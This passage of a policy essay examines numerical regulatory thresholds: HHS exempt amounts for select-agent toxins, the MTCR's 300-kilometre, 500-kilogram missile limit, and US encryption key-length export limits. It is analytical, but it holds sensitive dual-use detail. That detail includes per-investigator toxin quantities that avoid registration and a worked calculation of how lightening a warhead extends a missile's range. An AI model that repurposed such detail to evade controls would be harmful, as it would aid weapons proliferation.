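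The rule aggregates only each investigator's stock of a single toxin, counting all vials wherever they are. Different toxins count separately, with no formula for combining them like the one for radioactive sources. Under the programme's guidance, an institution need not register as long as each of its investigators stays within the limit. A university with ten such investigators could therefore hold up to ten times the limit and still be exempt, while a university with a single investigator slightly over the limit would have to register.

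The practice of exempting small amounts of toxin is about as old as the select agent programme. By March 2003 the CDC had a web page called *Toxin Amounts Permissible Per Principal Investigator*. An older federal list, which HHS also administered, exempted weaker toxins for biomedical research, defined as those for which the dose that killed half the test animals was more than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. The quantity a researcher held made no difference. The present amounts take account of both potency and weight, which makes them a better proxy for harm.

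There is hardly any published discussion of whether the investigator is the right unit for setting exempt amounts. No official review of the question appears to exist, and the comments that HHS summarised in its notices are mostly about which agents to list and how large the amounts should be. The closest comment is a 2016 request for wording on transfers within an institution. HHS made no change because, it said, its rules already dealt with transfers between people covered by the same registration certificate.

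Counting by investigator has some merit because the investigator orders the toxin, knows what the project needs and can be held responsible for what happens to it, whereas a large university may have no single person who knows what is in every freezer. If the main worry is a researcher who misuses their own stock, the amount under that researcher's control is the relevant one. It is less relevant to theft by an outsider, who would not care which investigator a vial belonged to. The thresholds for guarding nuclear material apply to the whole store.

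Some institutions track exempt toxin amounts themselves. The National Institutes of Health's *Exempt Toxin Program Requirements* sets inventory and security rules for exempt quantities on all NIH campuses. Virginia Tech requires its researchers to tell the university's responsible official immediately if they exceed a limit.

### How HHS chose the amounts

HHS has explained its current exempt amounts more fully than most regulators in this field have explained theirs. For the 2016 proposal, the Department of Homeland Security modelled attacks with different quantities of each toxin and estimated how many people would receive a dose that kills or poisons half of those who receive it. HHS then proposed amounts that would expose fewer than 10 people to such a dose by inhalation, or fewer than 100 by ingestion.

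The exempt amount is thus an estimate of how much toxin a person could have without being able to cause mass casualties. It is not a safe amount, and HHS did not claim it was. Hafstad's weight cap for uranium was meant to rule out even one weapon, but HHS had to decide how many victims were few enough to leave to other laws. The 2016 Federal Register notice gives the figures of 10 and 100 but no reasons for them.

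Congress had said HHS should consider the needs of children when listing a toxin, but the inhalation model assumed the same adult weight for everyone. HHS acknowledged that this made no allowance for the lower doses that would harm a child. But the modellers also left out many of the practical difficulties of an attack, which would tend to make the estimates overstate the danger.

The new exempt amount for botulinum neurotoxin was double the old one, rising from 0.5 milligrams to 1. The amount rose tenfold for ricin and twentyfold, from 5 milligrams to 100, for staphylococcal enterotoxins, a cause of food poisoning. The 2017 Federal Register notice reports ten comments in favour of the increases and five against, two of them only about ricin. HHS adopted every increase as proposed and later delayed the start by a month, to 21 March 2017.

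One commenter questioned whether the attack scenarios had much to do with preventing significant harm. The two commenters who objected to the ricin increase thought it would put laboratory workers at greater risk and give people with bad intentions access to more material. On the risk to workers, HHS replied that a fatal laboratory accident with the exempt amount was unlikely.

Another commenter wanted HHS to consider how much toxin researchers need. HHS refused because it considered this subjective, since a small academic laboratory and a company developing detection tests need very different amounts. The burden on research was therefore not the official reason for the increases, although they presumably spared some laboratories from registering. Burden counts for more elsewhere in the programme. Researchers complained for years that the rules were delaying work on vaccines and tests for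 brucellosis, a livestock disease that people can catch, and in December 2024 HHS removed three species of bacteria that cause it from its list. HHS gave medical reasons, but also cited the commenters' unanimous support.

HHS's refusal to set the limits by what laboratories wanted is defensible, because it would have had to raise them whenever research became more ambitious, even though the toxins were just as dangerous. But a limit based only on harm can fall just below the amount an ordinary experiment uses, and the researcher must then choose between running a smaller experiment and complying with the full select agent rules.

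### The toxin HHS overlooked

HHS must review the list at least every two years, but the history of conotoxins, which come from the venom of sea snails, suggests that this deadline is not enough to keep the amounts up to date. In 2016 HHS proposed removing the listed conotoxins because it considered their toxicity low compared with the other toxins on the list and thought that collecting a dangerous quantity would deplete the snail population.

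Part of the case for deregulating conotoxins had been their natural scarcity. One commenter objected that chemists could make them synthetically, without the snails, and that their toxicity was in line with that of other marine toxins on the list. HHS came to agree and kept conotoxins on the list, as it explained in its January 2024 Federal Register proposal, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*.

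HHS did not propose a new exempt amount for conotoxins in 2016 because it expected to delist them, so their limit stayed at 100 milligrams while every other toxin's rose. HHS described this as inadvertent. It proposed 200 milligrams in 2024 and received eight comments, all favourable. The new limit took effect on 16 January 2025, almost eight years after the other increases. HHS said that conotoxins' lethal doses were comparable to those of toxins with much higher limits, which makes it hard to see why it stopped at 200. Saxitoxin and tetrodotoxin, the two marine toxins in the commenter's comparison, have limits of 500 milligrams. HHS attributed the new figure to the Homeland Security model but did not publish the calculation.

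The public has put little pressure on HHS to change the amounts either. In March 2020 HHS asked for views on the listed toxins and said it was considering new amounts for three of them, including botulinum neurotoxin (Federal Register, 2020). Of the 335 comments it received on the whole notice, 325 supported removing one or more of the brucellosis bacteria, and none said whether any toxin's amount should go up or down. HHS guessed that this was because there was too little evidence about lethal doses in humans, and it left the three amounts unchanged.

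### Checking who receives a toxin

A limit on what someone holds at any one time does not limit how much they receive over a year. HHS was concerned that a person might split orders to build up a hidden stockpile, keeping each one below the exempt amount. So the exemption applies only if the person transferring the toxin first uses "due diligence" to make sure that the recipient has a legitimate need for it, such as medical treatment or research.

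Due diligence is a standard, in Kaplow's sense, attached to a numerical rule. The 2016 notice describes it as the care that a reasonable and prudent person would take in the circumstances, and says there is no absolute measure of it. A supplier can therefore treat a hospital it has dealt with for years differently from an unfamiliar buyer, but suppliers must guess how much checking is enough.

In 2017, HHS addressed part of that problem by specifying that the sender must record the recipient's name, institution and contact details, the toxin, the total amount and the recipient's stated need for it. The CDC can inspect or copy these records without warning. The sender must also report any suspicious activity involving a listed toxin and any known or suspected violation of federal law. The recipient check applies to every transfer, unlike export law's catch-all controls, so it burdens honest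 suppliers more but depends less on someone already being suspicious.

### Holdings above the limit

An investigator who exceeds the limit, even briefly, loses the exemption for the whole stock of that toxin, not just the excess. Possession without registration can then lead to civil, criminal or administrative penalties. The rules have no intermediate category with lighter duties, such as a short annual report, between the recipient check and full registration.

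A registered organisation does not regain the exemption just by reducing its stock of a toxin below the limit. In 2016 HHS proposed to write into the regulations its existing policy that a registered organisation must meet all the requirements for every toxin on its registration, even if it has little or none. A chemical plant, by contrast, leaves the Risk Management Program once its stocks fall below the thresholds. The stricter approach saves inspectors from working out which rules applied on which day, but it gives a laboratory that needs slightly more than the limit for one experiment a strong reason to avoid registering.

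These rules depend on people knowing what they have. Since the regulations took effect in 2003, organisations have reported at least 100 cases of discovering a listed germ or toxin that they were not registered to hold. Many of the samples belonged to researchers who had left without handing them over to anyone. Some were labelled with obsolete names, and others had been in laboratories since decades before the programme began. In January 2024 HHS proposed a specific duty to report such discoveries. That December it finalised only the changes to the list and left the reporting duty for a later rule.

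## The 300-kilometre, 500-kilogram limit for missiles

The main international threshold for missiles combines a range of 300 kilometres with a payload of 500 kilograms, and a missile has to reach both to fall under the strictest controls. Engineers can usually increase a missile's range by reducing its payload, which makes the rule harder to apply than a limit on milligrams of toxin.

The rule belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom announced in April 1987. The regime is an understanding among governments whose industries supply missile technology, not a treaty. Its members, now 35, promise to apply the same export guidelines through their own laws. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, no member can veto another's exports and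 the regime has no penalties, although American law provides for sanctions. Members also promise to consult each other before approving a sale that another member has already refused, so that a firm in one country can't simply take an order that a firm in another has lost.

The guidelines cover ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, space rockets and drones, but not aircraft with pilots, which can also carry nuclear bombs. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, reports that when the guidelines were launched, an American official gave two reasons for leaving these aircraft out. The first was that missiles offered far more speed and surprise. The second, which is unrelated to how dangerous aircraft are, was that there was no feasible way to impose comparable controls on an aircraft market worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

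### Where the numbers came from

American policy on missile exports initially had no numerical limit. The White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982), a directive signed by President Reagan, directed agencies to hinder the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. These included any missile that someone could reasonably modify to carry a warhead "a significant distance", meaning beyond the immediate battlefield. Officials then had to turn this description into a rule that a licensing clerk could apply, as the Atomic Energy Commission had done with "less than weapons grade" in 1954.

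Speier (1995), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, gives a first-hand history of how they did it. Richard Speier was a Pentagon official who helped design and negotiate the regime. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a policy brief from a Washington think tank, reprints his passage on the numbers. On 3 June 1983 a Pentagon working group tentatively chose three:

- The payload was 500 kilograms. A staff member at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload the countries of concern were likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms.
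- The range was 300 kilometres. The group looked at Korea, the most compact region to which nuclear-capable missiles seemed likely to spread. An army there would want to keep its missiles well behind the front and still hit targets well beyond it.
- The accuracy was 10 kilometres, meaning that half the missiles would land within that distance of the target. With larger misses, a 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a spread-out city would do significantly less damage.

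The regime's definition kept the numbers for range and payload but dropped the one for accuracy. An accuracy limit would have been awkward to apply, because a government deciding on a licence can estimate range and payload from a missile's size and fuel but would need test results to judge its accuracy.

Other accounts explain the range a little differently. Bowen writes that the distances referred mainly to the Middle East. Ozga's *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (1994) cites a Canadian government release, according to which 300 kilometres matched the distances in most of the likely war zones and was convenient, workable and achievable as a basis for export controls. These accounts are compatible, as the number could have come from a map of Korea and then survived the negotiations because seven governments found it acceptable.

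The limit was easy to accept partly because it did not affect most existing trade. CSIS notes that in 1987 the Soviet Scud was the only widely held ballistic missile above the threshold. Members regularly sold smaller rockets, and a lower limit would have covered those sales too.

The payload figure was cautious for its time, since it was near the bottom of the Livermore estimate. But it was one person's forecast for the "medium-term future" of 1983, and the regime still uses it. Soon after the regime began, British ministers were asked about lowering the limits. One replied that there were no plans to do so, according to Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament. A year later, another said that the numbers were meant to stop the spread of nuclear delivery systems and that the government would need to look carefully at any change (Hansard, 1991).

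### The two categories

Category I contains complete missiles, rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their major parts, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance systems. Members accept a "strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever the buyer says they are for. They may approve an export on rare occasions, after the buyer's government gives binding assurances about how it will use the item and promises not to pass it on. The guidelines forbid exports of factories for Category I items altogether, because a country that buys a factory can become a supplier.

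Category II is a longer list of propellants, materials, components and test equipment, most of which have civilian uses. Members decide on these exports case by case. In the United States, the Commerce Department handled most of the dual-use items. Its *Missile Technology* (2001) reports that the department received 942 licence applications for missile-related exports in the 2000 fiscal year. It approved 717, denied 46 and returned 139 without a decision, and 40 were still pending. The department explained that exporters usually ask informally first and don't apply when they expect a refusal. The 46 denials are therefore a poor measure of how many sales the rules prevented.

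Space rockets were the most contentious item in the negotiations. They are in Category I because they use virtually the same technology as ballistic missiles, and countries had already diverted civilian rocket technology to military programmes. Bowen reports that the United States took about 18 months to persuade all its partners to control them. Even then, France thought that members should be free to help peaceful space programmes. The first Bush administration had to persuade the French government not to sell rocket-engine technology to India and Brazil.

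### Range for payload

A seller could try to avoid Category I by advertising a missile with a heavy warhead and a range of 280 kilometres. The buyer could then fit a lighter warhead and fly it farther. The regime's technical annex addresses this by requiring governments to consider the trade-off between range and payload. They must assess whether the missile could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, even if the seller advertises it with a different load.

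An invented missile shows how little the seller needs to change. It weighs 4,000 kilograms at launch, of which 2,500 are fuel, 700 are the empty rocket and 800 are the warhead. Its advertised range is 280 kilometres. According to the standard rocket equation, its speed when the fuel runs out is

speed = exhaust speed × ln(weight at launch ÷ weight when the fuel is gone)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the full warhead, the weights are 4,000 and 1,500 kilograms. With a 500-kilogram warhead they are 3,700 and 1,200, and the missile ends up about 15 percent faster. Over short distances, range grows roughly with the square of speed, so it rises by about 32 percent. The calculation ignores air resistance and the effect of gravity during the climb, but it is good enough to show the pattern.

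| Warhead | Approximate range |
|---|---|
| 800 kg | 280 km |
| 720 kg | 300 km |
| 500 kg | 370 km |

With a warhead 80 kilograms lighter, the missile can reach 300 kilometres while still carrying far more than 500 kilograms. It therefore belongs in Category I, even though its advertised range is below 300 kilometres.

The United States and China disagreed over whether the M-11, a missile China developed for export in the 1980s, exceeded the limits. The M-11 had a range of 280 kilometres, but according to Bowen, the Bush administration claimed that with a smaller warhead it could fly more than 300 kilometres and still carry more than 500 kilograms. The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese organisations for transferring M-11 technology to Pakistan, then lifted them in 1992 as part of a deal in which China promised in writing to observe the guidelines.

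The trade-off also matters for the Scud-B, the missile that worried the regime's founders most. The Soviet Union sold it to several Arab countries, and Bowen gives its range as 280 kilometres. Its standard warhead weighs about a tonne, so it too can exceed 300 kilometres with a lighter one. If governments had considered only its normal range, the Scud-B would have been exempt.

### Just below the line

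The Iskander-E, the export version of a ballistic missile that Russia's army uses at longer ranges, has an advertised range of about 280 kilometres and a payload of about 480 kilograms. On the advertised figures, no change in payload would put it in Category I. If a buyer lightened the warhead to reach 300 kilometres, the payload would be even further below 500 kilograms, and if the buyer raised the payload to 500 kilograms, the range would fall below 280 kilometres. The M-11, by contrast, had a large enough payload that a buyer could lighten it to reach 300 kilometres and still deliver 500 kilograms.

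BrahMos, a cruise missile that India and Russia developed together, had an advertised range of 290 kilometres. Russia had been a member of the regime since 1995, but India did not join until June 2016. Within a year of India joining, the partners had tested a version with a longer range, reportedly about 450 kilometres. The warhead is well under 500 kilograms, so the original range was probably kept to 290 kilometres mainly because of a Category II rule, not Category I. Since 1993, that rule had covered any missile with a range of 300 kilometres or more, whatever its payload.

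Joining the regime does not formally entitle a country to buy more. Ozga reported in 1994 that the United States still required assurances about end use from every fellow member except Canada, while some other members thought a member was less likely to misuse what it bought. The BrahMos extension fits the second view. India's membership made it politically easier for Russia to help with a longer-range missile, but the threshold did not change.

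Two missiles are too few for the usual statistical test of bunching, though a range of 290 kilometres is hard to explain by military need. Because of the limit, the buyers in both cases got shorter-range missiles than the designers could have supplied. For the BrahMos, this lasted only until the politics changed, since much of the work on a 290-kilometre missile also applies to a 450-kilometre one.

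South Korea's geography had suggested the 300-kilometre figure, which the Pentagon group chose as the shortest range that planners in Korea would find useful. South Korea's planners evidently wanted a much longer range, but the country was subject to explicit limits for four decades. In 1979 it agreed with the United States to build no missile with a range of more than 180 kilometres. The two governments later raised the limit to 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload, a change that CSIS dates to 1997 and the Arms Control Association to 2001, when South Korea joined the regime. They raised it to 800 kilometres in 2012 so that South Korean missiles could reach all of North Korea, and abolished it in 2021.

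### The Black Shaheen dispute

Measuring range is harder for a cruise missile than for a ballistic one. Like a small jet aircraft, a cruise missile burns less fuel per kilometre in the thin air at high altitude, but it usually flies low to avoid radar. The same missile with the same fuel could therefore fly less than 300 kilometres near the ground and more than 300 at high altitude.

This became a practical problem in the late 1990s, when Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, an air-launched cruise missile related to their own Storm Shadow and SCALP. American officials objected that the missile belonged in Category I. Britain and France went ahead with the sale, which the regime allowed because each member decides on its own exports.

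The annex now defines range as the greatest one-way distance a missile can travel with full tanks and no wind. For cruise missiles and drones, the calculation assumes the speed and altitude that use the least fuel. A seller can no longer get a missile under the limit by quoting its range at low altitude or citing an electronic restriction that keeps it from flying farther. Members adopted this definition only after the Black Shaheen sale, by which time the regime was well into its second decade. Until then, they had argued over whether missiles exceeded 300 kilometres without an agreed way to measure range.

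### Changing the rule without changing the number

The Category I threshold is still 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms, but governments have changed what it covers, what happens when an item exceeds it, and which other rules apply below it.

| Change | Effect on the numbers | Effect on coverage or treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1993, intent test | None, but a missile of any size can now face a presumption of denial | Adds any missile that the exporting government judges is for delivering weapons of mass destruction |
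| 1993, range-only item | Keeps 300 km but drops 500 kg, in Category II only | Adds long-range missiles with light payloads |
| 2020, US policy on slow drones | None, but adds a speed limit of 800 km/h | Moves slower drones from Category I to Category II |
| January 2025, US policy on partners | None | Makes it easier to approve Category I exports to certain countries |
| September 2025, US policy on drones | None | Has officials review drones as they review fighter aircraft |

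The 1993 changes followed the Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for its missiles. Such warheads can weigh much less than a crude nuclear bomb, so the 500-kilogram limit did not protect against them. According to Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, members responded by extending the regime's purpose from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction. They also applied the presumption of denial to any missile or annex item that the exporting government judged, "on the basis of all available, persuasive information", was intended to deliver such weapons. Finally, they added the range-only item to Category II.

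Lowering the payload limit enough to cover chemical warheads would have put ordinary battlefield missiles under a presumption of denial. The intent test let members keep selling those missiles to buyers they trusted, but as the Arms Control Association points out, it made the decision more difficult and subjective. Two governments that agree on a missile's range may still have different intelligence about the buyer, or different reasons to want the sale. A catch-all control has the same weakness, and the Commerce Department admitted that cases which depend on what an exporter knew are difficult to detect and prosecute.

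The next problem was drones, which the founders had included because they could work like cruise missiles. But by the 2010s, armed forces were using large propeller-driven drones such as the American Reaper mainly to watch the ground for hours and sometimes to fire small missiles. A drone that cruises at 300 kilometres an hour passes the range limit after an hour, so in practice only the payload limit separated large drones from small ones. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, argued in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that the 1980s benchmark had not worked well as drones improved.

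The United States first tried to change the rule for all members of the regime. It presented a paper to them in 2017 and a formal proposal in March 2018, according to Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The proposal would have moved drones below a certain top speed to Category II, defined "cruise missile" and set out a way to measure a drone's speed. Changes to the annex need every member's agreement, which two years of talks did not produce. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones* reports that in July 2020 President Trump decided, without the other members' agreement, that the United States would treat certain drones that could not exceed 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in Category II. American manufacturers had lobbied for years for easier drone exports, as Arms Control Association's *U.S.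 Reinterprets MTCR Rules* notes.

Speed is a reasonable addition to the proxy. A slow drone is easier to shoot down, so it is a poorer way to deliver a nuclear weapon. Speed may matter less for spreading a chemical or biological agent, and the Congressional Research Service calls the effect on proliferation unclear. Vann Van Diepen, who led American policy on the regime for many years, warned in 2018 that loosening the rule for drones could later justify loosening it for conventionally armed missiles, since armies were using more of those too.

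The Biden administration kept the policy on slow drones and in January 2025 relaxed restrictions further for selected countries. CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* explains that a new memorandum set out when officials could overcome the presumption of denial, emphasising the buyer's non-proliferation record and export controls. The memorandum applied to all Category I systems, including missiles, but did not allow transfers of production facilities, according to the Washington Institute, another think tank.

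In September 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. The regime's founders had grouped drones with missiles in 1987 and left crewed aircraft out, so the United States now in effect treats drones as aircraft rather than missiles. ThePrint reported that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* quotes an American official who wanted the United States to be the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". This argument from foreign availability would be just as strong if drones were as dangerous as the founders feared.

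A US defence-industrial strategy published in 2026 allows for further loosening of missile technology limits for close allies, according to *Белый дом сообщил о планах упростить экспорт вооружений союзникам*, a report from the Russian regional news site 72news.ru.

All the American changes since 2020 were reinterpretations, probably because amending the annex would require the consent of 35 governments, including Russia's. Any member government can quickly reinterpret the guidelines on its own, so Turkey or South Korea could use the same reasoning to justify a sale that Washington dislikes.

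### What the regime slowed

Bowen concludes that in its first ten years the regime dramatically slowed the spread of missiles by making them more expensive and more politically damaging to develop. His best example is the Condor II, an Argentine rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres. Argentina described it as a satellite launcher, but American intelligence found in 1988 that the project was meant to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. Many of the suppliers were Western European firms, some in countries that had joined the regime the year before. The regime's members made the project a priority at their first policy meeting, in September 1988. Argentina cancelled it in 1990, which Bowen attributes largely to the technology embargo and American pressure.

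The Condor case is persuasive because the project depended on imported parts and ended after they became hard to get. Spector lists similar results elsewhere. Brazil ended two missile programmes, South Africa and Taiwan gave up theirs, and several East European countries destroyed their Category I missiles. But he points out that other events helped in almost all these cases, such as a change of government, the collapse of the Soviet Union or a wish to join Western institutions. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons in the same period, so it had much less need for missiles to carry them. Spector credits the regime with giving diplomats a standard they could press for when such an opportunity arose.

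That claim is more modest than Bowen's and easier to believe. A country that wanted good relations with the West had reason to give up its missiles, and the 300-kilometre, 500-kilogram limit identified which ones. North Korea had no such reason, since it was already under a broad embargo and missile sales were one of its main sources of income. It kept selling Scuds to Iran and Syria through the early 1990s despite American sanctions.

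Some of the successes are also less complete than they appear. Spector counts China's 1992 decision not to send M-9 and M-11 missiles to Pakistan as a success, but Bowen reports that China did transfer M-11 technology there. In 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, China promised to stop missile exports, but its firms continued to sell missile-related technology to several countries, including Iran and North Korea.

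Meanwhile, missile forces outside the regime grew. Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India (which joined only in 2016) all have ballistic missiles that can carry a nuclear warhead at least 1,200 kilometres. Spector calls the growth of these five forces the regime's most serious setback. He also notes that most countries have neither Category I missiles nor weapons of mass destruction. Many of those countries may never have wanted either, so their lack of these weapons is weak evidence that the controls worked.

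CSIS argues that the controls now do more harm than good. In its view, American refusals pushed Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own drone and missile industries and gave China customers for drones sold with fewer conditions. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, since all three countries had strong military reasons to build such weapons. Turkey and South Korea are also members of the regime, whose guidelines limit what a member exports but not what it builds for itself.

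The guidelines also do not limit what a member buys. Russia, a member since 1995, has been using missiles and drones from Iran and North Korea in its war against Ukraine.

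## Encryption key lengths in US export rules

Until the end of 1996 the United States treated most encryption products as munitions, the legal category that also covers missiles. Exporters needed an individual licence that named the customer. In 1992 officials began making an exception for products with short keys. Over the next eight years they raised the limit, added and later dropped conditions on it, and finally stopped relying on key length for most exports.

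Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key is one of 2<sup>40</sup> possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. Each added bit doubles that number. Raising a chemical reporting threshold by 40 percent lets firms keep 40 percent more of the chemical without reporting it, but raising a key-length limit by 40 percent, from 40 bits to 56, allows exports that take 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, times as much work to break by trying every key.

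This arithmetic assumes that the eavesdropper has no faster method than trying every key. As far as anyone outside government knew, that was true of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data. The assumption fails for public-key encryption, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. An attacker can break the most common kind by finding the factors of a very large number, which takes far less work than trying every key. Public keys therefore have to be much longer, and the export rules had a separate limit for them, usually 512 bits.

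### Why a government would permit weak encryption

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, advised the State Department on encryption exports. A limit on key length offered the NSA a compromise with business because, in principle, a short key would keep out a competitor but not an agency with far more computing power.

Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, compare using key length to separate civilian from military encryption with sorting guns by calibre. They argue that the comparison fails because a bank moving a billion dollars needs the same protection as a general sending a secret order. Key length is a good proxy for how hard a message is to read, but not for whether the sender is a soldier. Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, and both authors worked for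 Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser rules, so theirs is a participants' account.

Key length also doesn't measure all the harm encryption does to an eavesdropper. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, which is easy if they are in plain text. When few people use encryption, the encrypted messages stand out and the NSA can record them all, but when many people do, the messages fill up its disks, even if it could break any one of them. A million messages with 40-bit keys might therefore hamper the NSA more than a thousand with 128-bit keys.

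The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had requested, also argued that widespread encryption would make selecting messages vastly more difficult, even at the key lengths then easy to export. In the panel's view, going from 40-bit to 56-bit keys would make selection only a little harder, though the agency would decrypt fewer of the messages it selected.

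### Forty bits

Reason's *Code Words* (1992) dates the first agreement to 17 July 1992 and names the parties as the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association, but Diffie and Landau describe it as a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a maker of encryption software. That September, Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* reported that, under the agreement, the State Department would let companies export mass-market programs that used either of two RSA ciphers, RC2 and RC4, with 40-bit keys. One critic told Garfinkel that such short keys would create "a false sense of security".

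The 40-bit limit seems to have come only from bargaining. Diffie and Landau mention no calculation behind it, and they doubt that it pleased either side. HHS, by contrast, could say how many people an exempt amount of ricin might poison.

The limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and maintaining two compatible versions of a program was expensive. Selling a stronger version at home also made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everybody. Diffie and Landau think the government came to value this domestic effect at least as much as the foreign one.

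In January 1996 the software company Lotus found a way to sell 64-bit keys abroad under a 40-bit limit. Its Notes program encrypted 24 of the 64 bits so that only the NSA could read them, and attached them to each message. The NSA then had to search for only the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to search for all 64. An NSA official hoped that other companies would offer similar deals, according to Washington Technology's *Lotus Breaks Cryptography Coalition* (1996). Stewart Baker, a former NSA official, pointed out that customers might reject a product because of the government's involvement.

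### Fifty-six bits, with a condition

The Clinton administration wanted something like the Lotus arrangement for the whole industry. In 1993 it had proposed Clipper, an 80-bit standard for which federal agencies would hold the keys, but hardly anyone adopted it. It then proposed key recovery, in which a company or other approved party keeps a way to retrieve the user's key so that officials with legal authority can obtain it.

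At the end of 1996 the administration moved non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. For the next two years, a company could export 56-bit products, which exceeded the previous limit, if it promised to develop key-recovery products. Key recovery would make limits on key length unnecessary. The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US* reported a month into the scheme that most computer companies had rejected the condition.

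The National Research Council had already recommended a 56-bit limit without the condition. Its panel of 16 included 13 people with security clearances, and critics of the administration had expected it to side with the government. The panel proposed letting anyone export DES products easily and having the government raise the limit periodically as technology improved. It also wanted exporters to design their products so that customers could not make the encryption much stronger by running DES several times over the same message. Otherwise, customers could have combined short keys into a long one, the reverse of splitting a large stock into small ones to stay under a threshold.

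The panel judged that DES would be "good enough" for most purposes for another decade, because only the best-funded organisations could sustain an attack on it. That January, seven cryptographers had reached a much less optimistic conclusion in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), which assessed what a business would need against a range of attackers. They recommended at least 75 bits for existing data and 90 for new systems that had to last 20 years, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). The Business Software Alliance, an industry lobby, had hired them, but public experiments over the next three years supported their conclusion better than the panel's.

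### The public key searches

Anyone with enough computers could test the key-length limits by brute force, and from 1995 volunteers did so in public. *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, a survey by the Cambridge computer scientist Clayton, collects the results. A search can find the right key early by chance, so the last two columns of the table are a better guide to progress than the time taken.

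| Date | Key | Machines | Time | Share of keys tried | Keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 1995 | 40-bit | about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | just over half | 850,000 |
| August 1995 | 40-bit | those of about 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 47 percent | 4.5 million |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | about 250 idle university workstations | 3.5 hours | about a third | 28 million |
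| Spring 1997 | 56-bit DES | up to 14,000 in a day, over the internet | about 90 days | 52 percent | 4.8 billion |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit DES | volunteers' computers, over the internet | 39 days | 88 percent | 19 billion |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | one purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 25 percent | 89 billion |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | the same machine and internet volunteers | 22 hours | 22 percent | 199 billion |

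The 1995 key searches attacked a recorded session from the export version of Netscape's web browser. Netscape answered that breaking one session would cost at least $10,000 in computing time. A student, Andrew Twyman, then broke one on a single graphics computer, whose manufacturer put the cost at $584. Both companies had a commercial interest in their estimates, but even Netscape's figure would have been a small expense for a criminal who wanted a valuable file.

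Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, announced the 1997 result in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997) within hours of the contest's start. The message he decrypted read, "This is why you should use a longer key." He noted that students and employees at many large institutions had access to the same amount of computing power.

These results cast doubt on Diffie and Landau's estimate that an ordinary personal computer could have found a 40-bit key in about a month in 1992. If 120 workstations needed eight days to try half the keys three years later, a single one would have needed more than two years to do the same. The 40-bit limit was probably a little less weak when officials agreed to it than its opponents later remembered.

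The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built the 1998 machine in under a year for less than $250,000. It connected a personal computer to a large array of custom chips. EFF wanted to refute official claims that breaking one DES message would take a multimillion-dollar network of computers several months. According to the designers' account on Rambus's website, most of the money went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have cost much less.

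EFF was lucky to need only 56 hours. *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) gives the average as 4.5 days. It also says that cryptographers had been very accurately predicting the falling cost of such a machine since the 1970s. In 1993, for instance, Michael Wiener published a design that would cost $500,000 to develop and $100,000 to build, and would need 35 hours per key.

At the EFF machine's speed, the key lengths that mattered in the policy debate compare as follows.

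| Key length | Place in the debate | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | easy to export from 1992 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | exportable with conditions from 1996, and freely to most countries from 1998 | 9 days |
| 64 bits | international limit for mass-market products from 1998 | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | what customers had come to expect | about 10<sup>20</sup> years |

A government could have bought a few hundred such machines and decrypted a 64-bit message in about a week, but no plausible budget would have let it decrypt a 128-bit one. The panel could still say that its forecast had been about sustained attacks, since one machine that decrypts a message every few days does not threaten ordinary traffic. But the panel had expected attackers to need far more money than a small charity could raise.

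### The relaxations of 1998 and 2000

Two months after EFF's demonstration, the administration let companies export 56-bit products to nearly all countries after a single technical review. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* says that companies no longer had to submit or renew key-recovery plans. The government had dropped this condition of the 1996 bargain before the two years were up.

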